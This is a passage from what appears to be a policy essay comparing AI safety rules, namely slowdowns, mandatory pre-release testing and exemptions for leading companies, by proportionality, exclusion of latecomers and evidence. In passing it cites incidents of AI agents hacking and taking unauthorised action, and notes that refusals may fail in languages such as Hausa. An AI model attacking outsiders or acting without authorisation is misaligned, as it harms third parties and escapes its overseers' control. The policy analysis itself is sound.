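| Proportionate? | Only if the danger is large | Probably, if tests are quick | Doubtful |
| Less exclusionary means? | Testing, or a shorter pause | Public funding and enough testers | The same rule without the exemption |
| Independent evidence? | Some, but not enough for a long slowdown | Some, and the tests would add more | None that leaders are safer |
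| Latecomers compensated? | Little so far | Little so far | No |

A uniform slowdown is a poor way to protect the leaders, because it stops them from doing what they most want to do, although followers can end up more years behind. It is also costly. If it delays benefits worth $500 billion, its supporters need to show how likely it is to prevent harm, and the public evidence isn't yet good enough for that. They could make the slowdown easier to defend by keeping it short and tying any extension to test results. For instance, a government might pause training for three months after a model attacks outsiders without instructions, then end the pause unless independent testers find that the cause remains.

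Countries that impose a slowdown could compensate latecomers for the delay by paying to adapt existing models to local languages and needs. Amodei wants to share AI's benefits within his coalition, for example by coordinating the approval of new drugs, but this would do little for a poor country outside it.

Pre-release approval is a more mixed case because it depends on how the test is applied. The test binds the leader if Google and a newcomer both have to pass it and a foreign developer can submit a model on the same terms, but not if officials approve companies they know without properly testing their models. The incidents of 2026 are a good reason to test for hacking and for unauthorised action by agents, and approval would produce independent evidence that voluntary access may not. Since some of the danger appears before release, as at Hugging Face, testers would also need access to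 models that companies use only internally.

A mandatory test that can block a model's release is less exclusionary if there are enough testers to prevent a queue and public money pays for smaller companies' tests. If a mandatory test without the power to block a release worked as well, the government should choose that instead. It probably wouldn't for a model that could help someone make a virus, because publishing an alarming result wouldn't oblige the developer to act on it.

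Latecomers could gain from approval if they received the test results and early access to models that help them find weaknesses in their own systems. Some could also do part of the testing. *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries* (Wiaterek and Perlo, 2025) suggests that regional bodies such as the African AI Council could pool scientific talent, and that researchers should measure how safe models are in local languages. Those measurements would be useful in Britain as well as Nigeria, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Hausa.

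The rule that exempts existing leaders resembles both the petrol rule and the menthol exemption. Its defenders could say that the leaders' models have been in use for years and that withdrawing them would disrupt hospitals and businesses. That is a reasonable argument for exempting those older models, if a newcomer can release an equally capable model on the same terms. It doesn't justify exempting the companies themselves, because nobody yet depends on their future models.

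Better evidence that frontier models are dangerous can't justify a safety rule's exemption for the companies most likely to build the most dangerous ones. If the models turn out to be harmless, nobody needs the rule at all.
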